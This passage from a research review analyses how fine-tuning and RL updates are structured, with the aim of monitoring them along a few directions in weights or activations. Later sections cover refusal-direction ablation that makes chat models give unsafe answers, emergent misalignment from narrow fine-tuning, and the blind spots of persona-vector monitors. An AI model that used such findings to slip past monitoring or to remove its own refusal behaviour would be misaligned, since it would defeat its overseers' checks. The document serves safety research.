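B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The update has rank at most r and requires training r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 update requires training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Rank-1 updates to all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B require training about 3 million numbers, equal to 0.04% of the model's weight count.

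*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The researchers had expected this because a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most about one bit of information. With 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, training supplies at most about 320,000 bits, far fewer than the adapter's 3 million parameters can store. Supervised fine-tuning supplies information with every token, and on large datasets low-rank adapters kept up with full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity.

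Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix by

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V describe the two strongest singular directions of the original matrix, and each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix. Training adjusts only the parameters v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices can share. With 13 of these parameters, GRPO raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91%, and with 120 it reached 95%. SFT reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts.

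Some of the gain over the starting score of 76% may come from the format of the answers or the prompt. In another set of results in the same paper, which uses a different training setup, the same untrained model scores 88.2%, and training 13 numbers raises this only to 91.8%.

The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the model's average score across six sets of mathematics problems from 40.3% to 50.1%. This was about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, which raised the average to 55.2%.

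The result depends heavily on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a math-specialized model, training 196 parameters produced only 29% of the gain from full training, and training about 100,000 produced 80%. Llama models also needed more trained parameters than Qwen models. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), which compared more than 12 methods, found that drastically cutting the number of trained parameters severely limits reasoning.

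Morris and colleagues suggest that their model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. If so, 13 numbers were enough because this training had little to add to this model, and that count is a poor guide to how many numbers a model would need to learn something new.

None of this shows how training behaves without the limit. As Abro and Tahir point out, intrinsic dimension is a property of the optimization landscape, not of the weight change that training produces. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different singular structures.

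LoRA can also make an update look more concentrated than full fine-tuning would. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, compared the two in reinforcement learning and found that the largest singular value made up a greater share of the total under LoRA. Some of this difference comes from LoRA's limit on rank. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values, so the largest must be at least a sixteenth of their sum, whatever the model has learned.

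### Keeping one direction per matrix

Cai and colleagues tested which parts of an unconfined update matter by removing most of it. They kept only the rank-1 component of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the original model.

On average, the resulting models had 99.17% of the reasoning accuracy of the fully trained ones. The abstract reports 8 models and 7 training algorithms, but the introduction reports 13 and 10. The model families included Qwen, Llama and GLM, and the reinforcement learning methods included PPO, GRPO and DAPO.

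The abstract's figure of over 99% of the "performance gains" is a ratio of accuracies. Because the original model's accuracy is well above zero, this ratio overstates the share of the gain that was recovered. If the original model had 80% of the trained model's accuracy, a ratio of 99.17% would mean that about 96% of the gain was recovered.

A test on a simple form of poker also supports the view that a rank-1 version keeps nearly all of what was learned. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights learned the game by playing against itself. Early in training it won only 3% of the time against another company's model, so a high starting score cannot explain the later results. By the end it won 65% of the time, and the rank-1 version won 62%.

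Cai and colleagues also tested weaker components one at a time. The strongest component did best, and performance declined gradually as the singular value fell. Several weaker components still improved reasoning substantially, so the strongest direction within a matrix is not the only useful one. They conclude that these components have largely the same effect, although they are perpendicular to each other.

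Comparing the strongest directions with random ones would show more clearly how much more the strongest matter. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) makes this comparison for small networks trained from scratch. In one matrix of a small transformer, keeping the strongest 8 or so of 97 directions gave 99.7% accuracy. Keeping the same number of weak directions gave 1.0%, and keeping a random subspace of the same size gave 1.3%, both close to chance. The comparison would also be useful for large language models, because random changes to their weights sometimes improve their scores too.

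The rank-1 result also involves one direction per matrix, or 252 directions at once in Qwen3-8B. In one test, Cai and colleagues added the components to only some matrices, but each selection still included about a third of the matrices.

### Why the rescaling matters

In the DAPO updates, the strongest direction accounts for 19.3% of the update's length, or about 4% of its squared length. Scaling that direction up to the length of the whole update makes it about five times as strong as in the trained model. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, performance peaked at about 0.7 of the whole update's length, which is more than three times the direction's original strength.

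Amplifying one direction in each matrix is enough to reproduce the gain, but this does not show that those directions produced it in ordinary use. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, the amplified component is too small to have an effect at its original strength. If that is right, the strongest directions cannot have produced the gain alone in the trained model, and many directions must have contributed. This fits the finding that several components do similar work.

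Rescaling also complicates the comparison with other training methods. Cai and colleagues report that rank-1 dominance does not hold for SFT or for offline distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's answers. They found intermediate results for DPO and for online distillation, in which a model learns from another model's feedback on its own answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy.

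| Training method | Average update size | Strongest direction only | Strongest 10% | Strongest 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 62% | 75% | 93% |
| Online distillation | 1.46 | 56% | 72% | 89% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% | 4% | 47% |
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 1.5% | 3% | 23% |

The SFT figure of 2.5% is so low that adding the amplified strongest component must have broken the model. Useful changes lying in other directions would not be enough to explain it, because a component that did nothing would have left the model with its original ability. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.9% accuracy for the same original model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on the MATH problems from which MATH-500 is drawn, whereas the rank-1 SFT model solved almost none.

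That is unsurprising, because the SFT update was about a thousand times larger than the DAPO update and its strongest direction had to be made 13 times stronger. In the table, the strongest direction recovers less accuracy as the update gets larger. The contrast may therefore be partly due to update size, and not only to the difference between reinforcement learning and imitation. A fairer test would compare runs with updates of similar size.

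Rescaling cannot explain everything, however. Removing only the weakest 10% of directions requires hardly any rescaling, yet the SFT model still lost more than half its accuracy. The weak directions in that update seem to matter collectively.

### What the strongest directions leave out

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* partly replicates the rank-1 result. The researchers replaced the accumulated update with its rank-1 component every ten steps of GRPO training. Scores on new problems were only slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO, although rewards during training were much lower.

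But the strongest directions did not always preserve abilities other than mathematical reasoning. The researchers tested these abilities after extracting the rank-1 component from five finished models. In four of the five, accuracy on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge and judgement, was about 4 percentage points lower than in the fully trained model. General knowledge scores fell by about 3 points, and instruction-following fell in three of the four. The fifth model improved on most tests, but its training had included SFT as well as reinforcement learning.

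The researchers conclude that the weaker components preserve these other abilities, but the lower scores may instead result from amplifying the strongest component. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the starting point for one of the five, scored 78.3% on SafetyBench without any of the update, compared with 77.4% for the fully trained model and 73.2% for the rank-1 version. The ability was therefore present before training, and the weaker components did not have to supply it. The strongest component may do damage when amplified, or the others may normally offset its effects. In either case, a rank-1 version that recovers the mathematics score does not necessarily recover the rest of the trained model's behaviour.

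The strongest directions may carry something quite simple. Cai and colleagues had the original model continue from the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's reasoning, roughly its opening sentence, and it performed almost as well as the fully trained model. They suggest that reinforcement learning mainly activates reasoning patterns the model already has. A similar change of style would help explain how Morris and colleagues could improve a model by training only 13 numbers.

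Two updates can have the same effect on a model without sharing a direction. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* also compares the strongest component of a full update with a rank-1 LoRA adapter trained directly with GRPO. The two weight changes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine close to zero, although their output directions were better aligned than their input directions.

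Wei and colleagues report that "rank-1" updates preserve nearly all of the gain on MATH in three Qwen models, without rescaling. They use "rank-1" to mean the single direction that best fits the updates saved throughout training, with each matrix's update treated as one long list of numbers. That direction is itself a matrix and can have full rank, including all the weak singular directions. Their result therefore describes the path training takes and does not show that one singular direction per matrix is enough.

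## Whether training follows a straight line, and whether different runs share it

Watching a single axis would work best if every fine-tuning run followed the same straight line. This combines reading (b), that a run's path is nearly straight, with reading (d), that separate runs move along shared directions. Neither reading requires rank-1 updates. Both need careful testing, because a path with no preferred direction can appear to have one.

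### How a random walk comes to look straight

Researchers often study a training run by saving copies of the weights along the way and applying principal component analysis to them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long, purely random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in the first few components. The k-th component's share approaches 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. A first component that accounts for well over half of the variance therefore isn't enough to show that training followed one dominant direction.

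The steps of such a walk are equally likely to go in any direction, and each is nearly perpendicular to all the others. But each saved copy is the running total of the steps so far. Copies saved close together share almost all their steps, while an early copy and a late one share few, so the spread is greatest between the beginning and the end. The analysis in effect splits the walk into waves, with movement along the k-th component going through k half-cycles during the run. Slower waves grow larger because they have longer to build up before reversing. A wave's height is proportional to 1/k and its variance to 1/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the slowest wave accounts for 6/π², or about 61%, of the total variance.

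A random walk even appears to progress steadily along its first component. Its position follows half a cosine wave from one extreme to the other, and a straight line fitted against time explains 99% of the variation (R² = 0.99). A new random walk would look just as steady, but its first component would be almost perpendicular to the old one.

Biologists have met the same problem with influenza. *On State-Space Reduction in Multi-Strain Pathogen Models* describes earlier work that placed strains of the H3N2 virus in an "antigenic space", where distance reflects how differently the immune system responds to them. The virus appeared to evolve along a single line, with strains from different years well separated along the first principal dimension. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, cite a 2018 paper on H3N2 by Moore, Ahmed and Antia. According to its title,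 high-dimensional random walks "can appear low dimensional". The line alone is therefore weak evidence of a constraint. Influenza still doesn't evolve at random, since immunity in the human population gives new variants an advantage.

The table compares a straight path at constant speed with a random walk whose steps all have the same length. "Net change" means the difference between a saved copy's weights and the starting weights.

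| Measure | Straight path | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | 100% | 61% |
| R² of progress along that component against time | 1 | 0.99 |
| Cosine between the net change at halfway and at the end | 1 | 0.71 |
| Average cosine between net changes, over all pairs of copies | 1 | 0.67 |
| Angle between successive steps | 0° | 90° |
| Growth in distance from the start when the number of steps quadruples | 4 times | 2 times |

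To support a claim of straightness, a measurement has to beat the value in the last column, and some of these measures leave little room for that. Suppose a walk takes 10,000 steps of length 1, and each step also moves it 0.01 in one fixed direction. It ends up 100 units forward and about 100 units sideways, so the steady movement accounts for half of the squared distance. Yet the first component's share rises only from 61% to about 74%. The last two rows of the table are more informative because they show whether the steps keep adding up.

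The baseline also depends on the step size. Many training schedules shrink the steps over time, so even a random walk settles on a direction early. If the steps become ten times smaller after a third of the run and ten times smaller again after two thirds, a random walk's net change after the first third is already within 6 degrees of its final direction.

### How straight training paths are

Real training has some steady movement. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the training of a linear image classifier and of ResNet-50, a much larger image network. The component variances in training resembled those of a random walk "with drift", meaning a steady bias in one direction.

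Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, examined the training paths of image networks and of language models with up to 12 billion weights, all trained from scratch. They calculated the cosine between every pair of saved copies. For ResNet-50 with a standard training recipe, the average was 0.76. In the language models, the average rose with size, from 0.68 to 0.82 across the three they highlight. They conclude that training paths are closer to a straight line than to a zigzag.

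However, their main measure makes paths look straighter than they are. It represents each copy as an arrow from the point where all weights are zero, so every arrow includes the starting weights. Singh and colleagues show that in very wide networks this alone pushes the cosines towards 1, because training changes the weights by much less than their initial size. Their explanation of why the cosine rises with model size is therefore about how far the weights move, not whether they move in a straight line.

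This matters even more in fine-tuning. Altaf compared seven pretrained models with their assistant versions and found a cosine of 0.99 or more between the weights in every pair. An update a tenth of the size of the original weights would give a cosine of 0.995 in any direction perpendicular to them.

Measuring from the starting weights is a fairer test. Singh and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 with the AdamW optimizer at five settings of weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. The average cosines ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. The highest came from a network that had failed to learn its training data properly, and the lowest from the most accurate one. A random walk would average 0.67 with equal steps, but about 0.8 with the shrinking steps described above. They compared their other ResNet-50 runs with a random walk on a matching schedule and found the real paths clearly more consistent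 in direction, though by a much smaller margin than one would expect from the cosines alone.

The individual updates do not follow a straight line. For much of the ResNet-50 training, the angle between the changes made in successive passes through the data was more than 90 degrees, so each change partly undid the one before. This happens when the steps are large compared with the width of a valley in the loss landscape. A step down one side lands on the other side, and the next step comes back. Singh and colleagues found that the angle dropped below 90 degrees just after each cut in the step size, as this explanation predicts. The late oscillations are small, so they barely affect the overall direction.

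Small movements can still matter for performance. Singh and colleagues froze all but 0.18% of ResNet-50's weights a third of the way through training, once the overall direction had settled. The network was about 10% less accurate than the fully trained one. When they froze the weights two thirds of the way through instead, it was only about 2% less accurate. The network therefore learned much between those two points with little change in its overall direction.

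### Forecasting from early checkpoints

Fine-tuning starts closer to its final weights than training from scratch does, and it usually takes smaller steps, so its path could be simpler. Cai and colleagues make the strongest claim of this kind. They say that in reinforcement learning, the largest component of each weight matrix's update changes linearly during training.

For each matrix, they took the output direction of that component at every saved copy and found the weighted sum of its entries that best tracked the model's accuracy. The average R² was 0.914. But the fit relates the direction to accuracy, not to the number of training steps. It also uses thousands of entries to fit a limited number of copies, with no held-out copies to test it. By a rough calculation, a direction that wandered at random while accuracy climbed steadily would score about 0.99, so 0.914 is not evidence of a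 straight path.

The fit gives some indication of which matrices matter. It was better in the feed-forward parts of the middle and later layers than in the attention parts, where the direction often turned irregularly. Cai and colleagues added the strongest components of only a third of the matrices to the original model, and it performed better when those matrices had a better fit.

Their forecasting method, AlphaRL, is a more convincing test. It has three steps:

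1. Record the strongest component of each matrix's update at several early copies, scaled to the size of the whole update, along with the accuracy of each copy.
2. Fit a linear relationship between the two.
3. Work backwards to the component that should match the finished model's accuracy, and add it to the original model.

The table gives average accuracy on six sets of reasoning problems, with and without the forecast, starting from 10% and 40% of the way through training. RLOO and DAPO are reinforcement learning methods related to GRPO.

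| Training run | At 10% | Forecast from 10% | At 40% | Forecast from 40% | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-8B | 39.4 | 43.4 | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO, Qwen3-8B | 39.9 | 43.7 | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| DAPO, Qwen3-14B | 47.0 | 50.0 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 60.9 |

The forecasts made 40% of the way through training recovered between about half and nearly all of the remaining gain, and those made at 10% recovered between a fifth and a half. A random walk could not produce this, because its past steps don't predict its future ones, and going further in the same direction would not improve the model. So reinforcement learning must keep improving the model in roughly the same direction for a substantial part of the run.

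Cai and colleagues express accuracy relative to that of the finished model, so using their method requires knowing or guessing the finished model's accuracy. The method predicts which weights will give that accuracy but does not predict the accuracy itself.

Forecasts from very early copies can also miss most of the later improvement. In the poker experiment, the model won 5% of its games after a tenth of the training. The forecast from that point raised this to 12%, while the finished model won 65%.

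Wei and colleagues kept nearly all of the gain on MATH using the one direction that best fits the saved updates, which also supports a persistent direction of improvement. Neither result requires the whole weight vector to move in a straight line, because both methods would still work if the weights also moved a lot in directions that hardly affect the score.

### Evolution strategies against GRPO

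Hoy and colleagues show that much of the movement can be wandering. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion weights, with evolution strategies and with GRPO, using 200 training examples for each of four tasks: Countdown, mathematics problems, chemistry questions and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. The table shows accuracy after training on each task separately.

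| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 rounds | Evolution strategies, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

After 100 rounds, evolution strategies did at least as well as GRPO on three of the four tasks, using about 4 times as much computation. After 300 rounds, they did at least as well on all four, using about 11 times as much. Hoy and colleagues then trained the model on the four tasks one after another, with 100 rounds of evolution strategies on each, and compared the weight updates.

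Evolution strategies had moved the weights a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, compared with 1 and 1.8 for GRPO. The average stable rank was between 1,078 and 1,100 for evolution strategies and between 60 and 103 for GRPO. A random matrix the size of this model's larger matrices would have a stable rank of about 1,100. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2–4% for evolution strategies.

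The two updates were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.0001 after the first task and 0.00027 after the fourth. Results for a Llama model with 3 billion weights were similar. Even so, Hoy and colleagues found no barrier between the two solutions. When they mixed the two models' weights in different proportions, accuracy stayed close to or above what they would expect from the two trained models.

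#### A random walk in flat directions

Most directions in the weights hardly affect the score. Along such a direction, a copy's score says nothing about whether its random noise was helpful, so averaging the noise according to the scores leaves a small random remainder. In the next round the remainder is different and unrelated. The weights therefore take a random walk, and after T rounds the expected squared distance from the start is

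α²Td/N,

where α sets the size of the step, d is the number of weights and N is the number of copies per round. For this experiment, α is 0.00075, T is 100, d is 4.02 billion and N is 30. The formula gives a distance of 86.8, and the measured distance was 87.3.

The agreement held over longer runs. When Hoy and colleagues trained both models for 500 rounds, the squared distance grew at a rate within 4% of the prediction. The main exceptions were the normalization weights, short lists of numbers that rescale the activations. Many of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as expected if the score held them in place.

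Even with perfectly reliable scores, less than one part in 100 million of the squared movement in a single round would lie along the gradient, the direction that improves the model. The model still learns because these small useful movements add up. GRPO produces much less random movement because it follows gradients, which are close to zero in flat directions. The GRPO model's distance from its starting point stopped growing after about 50 steps.

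In a principal component analysis of copies of the model saved during one of these long evolution strategies runs, the first component would account for roughly 61% of the variance but consist almost entirely of noise.

The random walk explains the size of the update well, but it doesn't fully explain the cosine. In Hoy and colleagues' theory, both methods make the same useful change, and evolution strategies add random movement to it. If the update from evolution strategies contained all of GRPO's update, the cosine after the first task would be about 1/87, or 0.011. The measured value is about a hundred times smaller. Evolution strategies moved only about 0.009 times as far along GRPO's direction as GRPO did. Either most of GRPO's update was also irrelevant to the task, or the two methods improved the model in largely different directions. In both cases, a model can learn the task without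 following GRPO's overall direction.

Of the two methods, evolution strategies are much closer to mutation and selection, and their update is far less concentrated. The comparison with evolution therefore suggests that changes in the weights should be diffuse. Concentration seems to come from following gradients, the part of fine-tuning least like Fisher's model.

#### Effects outside the task

Diffuse movement can do harm. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, however, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

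Hoy and colleagues also measured how much each stage of training changed the model's output probabilities on the task being trained and on the other three. The change on the other tasks averaged 53% of the change on the trained task for evolution strategies and 23% for GRPO. Each method was run three times, and the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 41 and 11 percentage points. In the single Llama comparison, after the first stage, GRPO had changed the outputs on the other tasks slightly more than evolution strategies had.

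Moving the model along GRPO's direction lowered scores on the general tests more per unit of distance than moving it along the evolution strategies direction or a random one. Evolution strategies lowered MMLU scores more overall because they moved the model almost a hundred times as far.

### What separate runs have in common

GRPO and evolution strategies search in very different ways, so comparing them is an extreme case. Altaf held the method fixed and tested reading (d) by comparing ordinary gradient-based fine-tunes of the same model on different data and with different random seeds.

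One measure is the overlap between the two updates' sets of 16 strongest output directions. Identical sets score 1, and random sets score 0.04 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.02 in SmolLM2-360M. The other measure is the cosine between the full updates, which also depends on their sign and on which inputs go with which outputs. Each repeated run used a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data.

| Pair of runs | Overlap, Qwen | Cosine, Qwen | Overlap, SmolLM2 | Cosine, SmolLM2 |
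|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, repeated | 0.32 | 0.189 | 0.51 | 0.420 |
| Wikipedia, repeated | 0.30 | 0.080 | 0.49 | 0.329 |
| Python code, repeated | 0.26 | 0.083 | 0.34 | 0.337 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.004 |
| Wikipedia and code | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 0.003 |

Even runs on the same kind of data were between 65 and 85 degrees apart. Runs on different data had output directions that overlapped four to six times more than random sets would, but their updates were almost exactly perpendicular. Altaf concludes that the overlap reflects output directions that fine-tuning tends to use whatever the data, rather than a shared change to the model. Two updates can use the same output directions with opposite signs or in response to different inputs.

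Shared vocabulary made updates more similar. The cosine between the update from training on Wikipedia and the update from training on the same articles with scrambled words was 0.068 in Qwen and 0.100 in SmolLM2, far higher than between the Wikipedia and code updates. Some of the similarity between two runs may therefore be unrelated to the skill their developers want to teach.

The preference-training runs show why the sign matters. The overlap between two runs on real preferences (0.28) was almost the same as the overlap between a real run and the control with half its pairs swapped (0.27). The cosine was 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. The cosine therefore separates real preferences from swapped ones, although some of the agreement may come from shared training pairs. The control used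 all the pairs from the first real run but only 16% of those from the second.

These results are compatible with a weak form of *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, which proposes that networks trained on unrelated data share a low-rank subspace in each layer. The overlaps of 0.12 to 0.22 are real but far from complete, and they come from fine-tunes that began from identical weights. Testing a stronger form would require new models, because nine principal components always describe the differences among ten fine-tunes exactly. The test would measure how much of an eleventh fine-tune's update lies in the subspace fitted to the first ten, compared with a random subspace of the same size.

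### The main directions of the pretrained weights

Shared directions could also come from the pretrained matrices, which have their own strongest singular directions, much as a population has its lines of least resistance. If every fine-tune followed these directions, a monitor could calculate the relevant axes before fine-tuning began.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule of this kind. Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers updates the model "off the principals", meaning away from the main directions of the pretrained weights. As Altaf notes, Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA, a low-rank training method, introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, whereas full fine-tuning does not.

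Reinforcement learning can also work within the main directions. The TinyLoRA method of Morris and colleagues confines each matrix's update to the two strongest singular directions of the original matrix, yet it produced large gains in mathematics. A developer who watched only those two directions would see everything TinyLoRA did to the weights, but could miss most of the changes from an ordinary reinforcement learning run that gave the model similar skills.

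## Directions in activations that track a change in behaviour

A developer can also measure a model's activations instead of its weights. According to reading (e), a change in behaviour runs along one direction in activations. This reading has the best experimental support of the five, because researchers can shift a model's activations along a direction and observe the effect. However, most of that support comes from a few closely related kinds of fine-tune, and several studies have found that one direction is not enough.

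### Extracting a direction and measuring along it

To find the direction for a trait, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite, and compare the activations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each with the same 30 questions. They recorded the activations at one layer as the model finished reading each prompt, which gave 150 readings per side. The direction is the average of one side minus the average of the other, scaled to length 1. Because both sides use the same questions, the subtraction largely cancels the effect of the topics and leaves the effect of the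 instructions.

To measure a fine-tune, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model before and after training and averaged the activations each time. If d is the direction, the shift along it is

(average after) · d − (average before) · d,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.

Suppose a model has three activations instead of thousands, and their average is (5, 1, 6) when it follows cruel instructions and (2, 1, 2) when it follows kind ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0, 0.8). On neutral prompts, the average is (1, 2, 1) before fine-tuning and (4, 14, 5) afterwards. The projections onto d are 1.4 and 6.4, so the model has moved 5 units along the "cruel" direction. But the whole shift is (3, 12, 4), which has length 13. It includes a component of length 12 perpendicular to d, which someone who measured only the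 projection would miss.

A shift along d might merely accompany a change in behaviour, so researchers test whether it can cause one:

- Steering adds a multiple of d to the activations of the original model while it runs. Adding 5d to (1, 2, 1) gives (4, 2, 5), which has the same projection as the fine-tuned model. If the original model now behaves like the fine-tuned one, movement along d is enough to cause the change.
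- Ablation removes the activations' component along d. It turns (4, 14, 5) into (0.16, 14, −0.12), whose projection is zero. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that component.

Neither test shows that d is the only direction that would work.

### From refusal to persona vectors

The best-known result of this kind is about refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that one difference-of-means direction passed both tests in each chat model they examined. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token made them refuse less and give more unsafe answers, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

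Later studies found more structure. *Minionese* (2026) describes two from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each of which could control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for the harmfulness of a request from a direction for refusing it, so a trick that stops a model from refusing can leave the harmfulness signal intact.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model cannot do. Yet steering along any of the 11 directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Distinct directions can evidently have similar effects, so successfully steering a model along one direction is weak evidence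 of how many there are.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the approach to character traits such as evil and sycophancy, and called the resulting directions persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes their procedure. The model writes answers, and a second model scores each one from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only answers that pass on both scores, and average the activations over the words of each answer. People have since used persona vectors to steer models, monitor fine-tuning and filter unsafe training data. *Where is the Mind?* reports that the vectors predicted and controlled the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced.

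The evil vector is sensitive as a monitor but not very specific. Nghiem and colleagues used it to classify 468 saved copies of models in training, and counted a copy as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The vector missed 8 of the 217 dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones.

Overlap between traits may explain some of these false alarms. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), fine-tuning on human advice moved a model 1.5 standard deviations along the evil direction, but 2.4 along the impolite direction and 2.1 along the apathetic one. A model that has become blunt may therefore register as somewhat evil. Each direction is named after the prompts used to extract it, and a shift along it need not mean the model has acquired the trait.

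### The direction shared by emergently misaligned models

Emergent misalignment is the most important test case for reading (e), because training on one narrow topic changes behaviour on many others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course.

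Other researchers produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Anna Soligo and colleagues then extracted misalignment directions from models trained on different data sets. The directions were similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8, whereas random directions would be nearly perpendicular.

The models also seem to rely on some of the same attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights separately on the medical, financial and sports data, then ranked each version's attention heads by their contribution to the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five in all three versions. Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the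 original model cut misaligned answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports.

But in all three of these data sets, a user asks for advice and an assistant gives it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from models trained on other kinds of data. The "unpopular tastes" set consists of chat about odd aesthetic preferences. For the rows marked "as code", they rewrote the same content as programming exercises.

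| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

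The shared direction is thus common to a family of similar data sets that does not include insecure code, the data set that started this line of research. Insecure code also causes weaker misalignment, which could make its direction harder to estimate. But a noisy estimate would not explain why misalignment rose significantly when Li and colleagues ablated the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice. Ablating that model's own direction reduced its misalignment.

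They also found that misalignment varies predictably from prompt to prompt. For 822 prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activations on the fine-tuning data. The greater the distance, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set. A monitor that averages over a fixed set of neutral prompts could therefore miss a change that mostly affects prompts unlike them.

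Nadaf's experiments support a shared structure with several dimensions. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics, including code. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the four overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with an expected 0.0008 for random subspaces. So code shares this structure when the model reads about a reckless speaker, although Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on insecure code moved models in a different direction.

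Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

#### Is it an axis of harm or an axis of fine-tuning?

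Nghiem and colleagues looked for a dominant axis in the shifts. They fine-tuned each of their four models three times on each of four data sets, one of them harmless mathematics, and recorded each run's shifts along the seven traits. One combination of traits, mainly less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking, accounted for 78.6% of the variance among the 48 runs.

In simulations with shifts of the same sizes but random directions, the first component could account for about 54%, partly because the seven trait directions overlap. The measured 78.6% is higher than this, so the axis is real, but it is less dominant than it would be if the baseline were zero.

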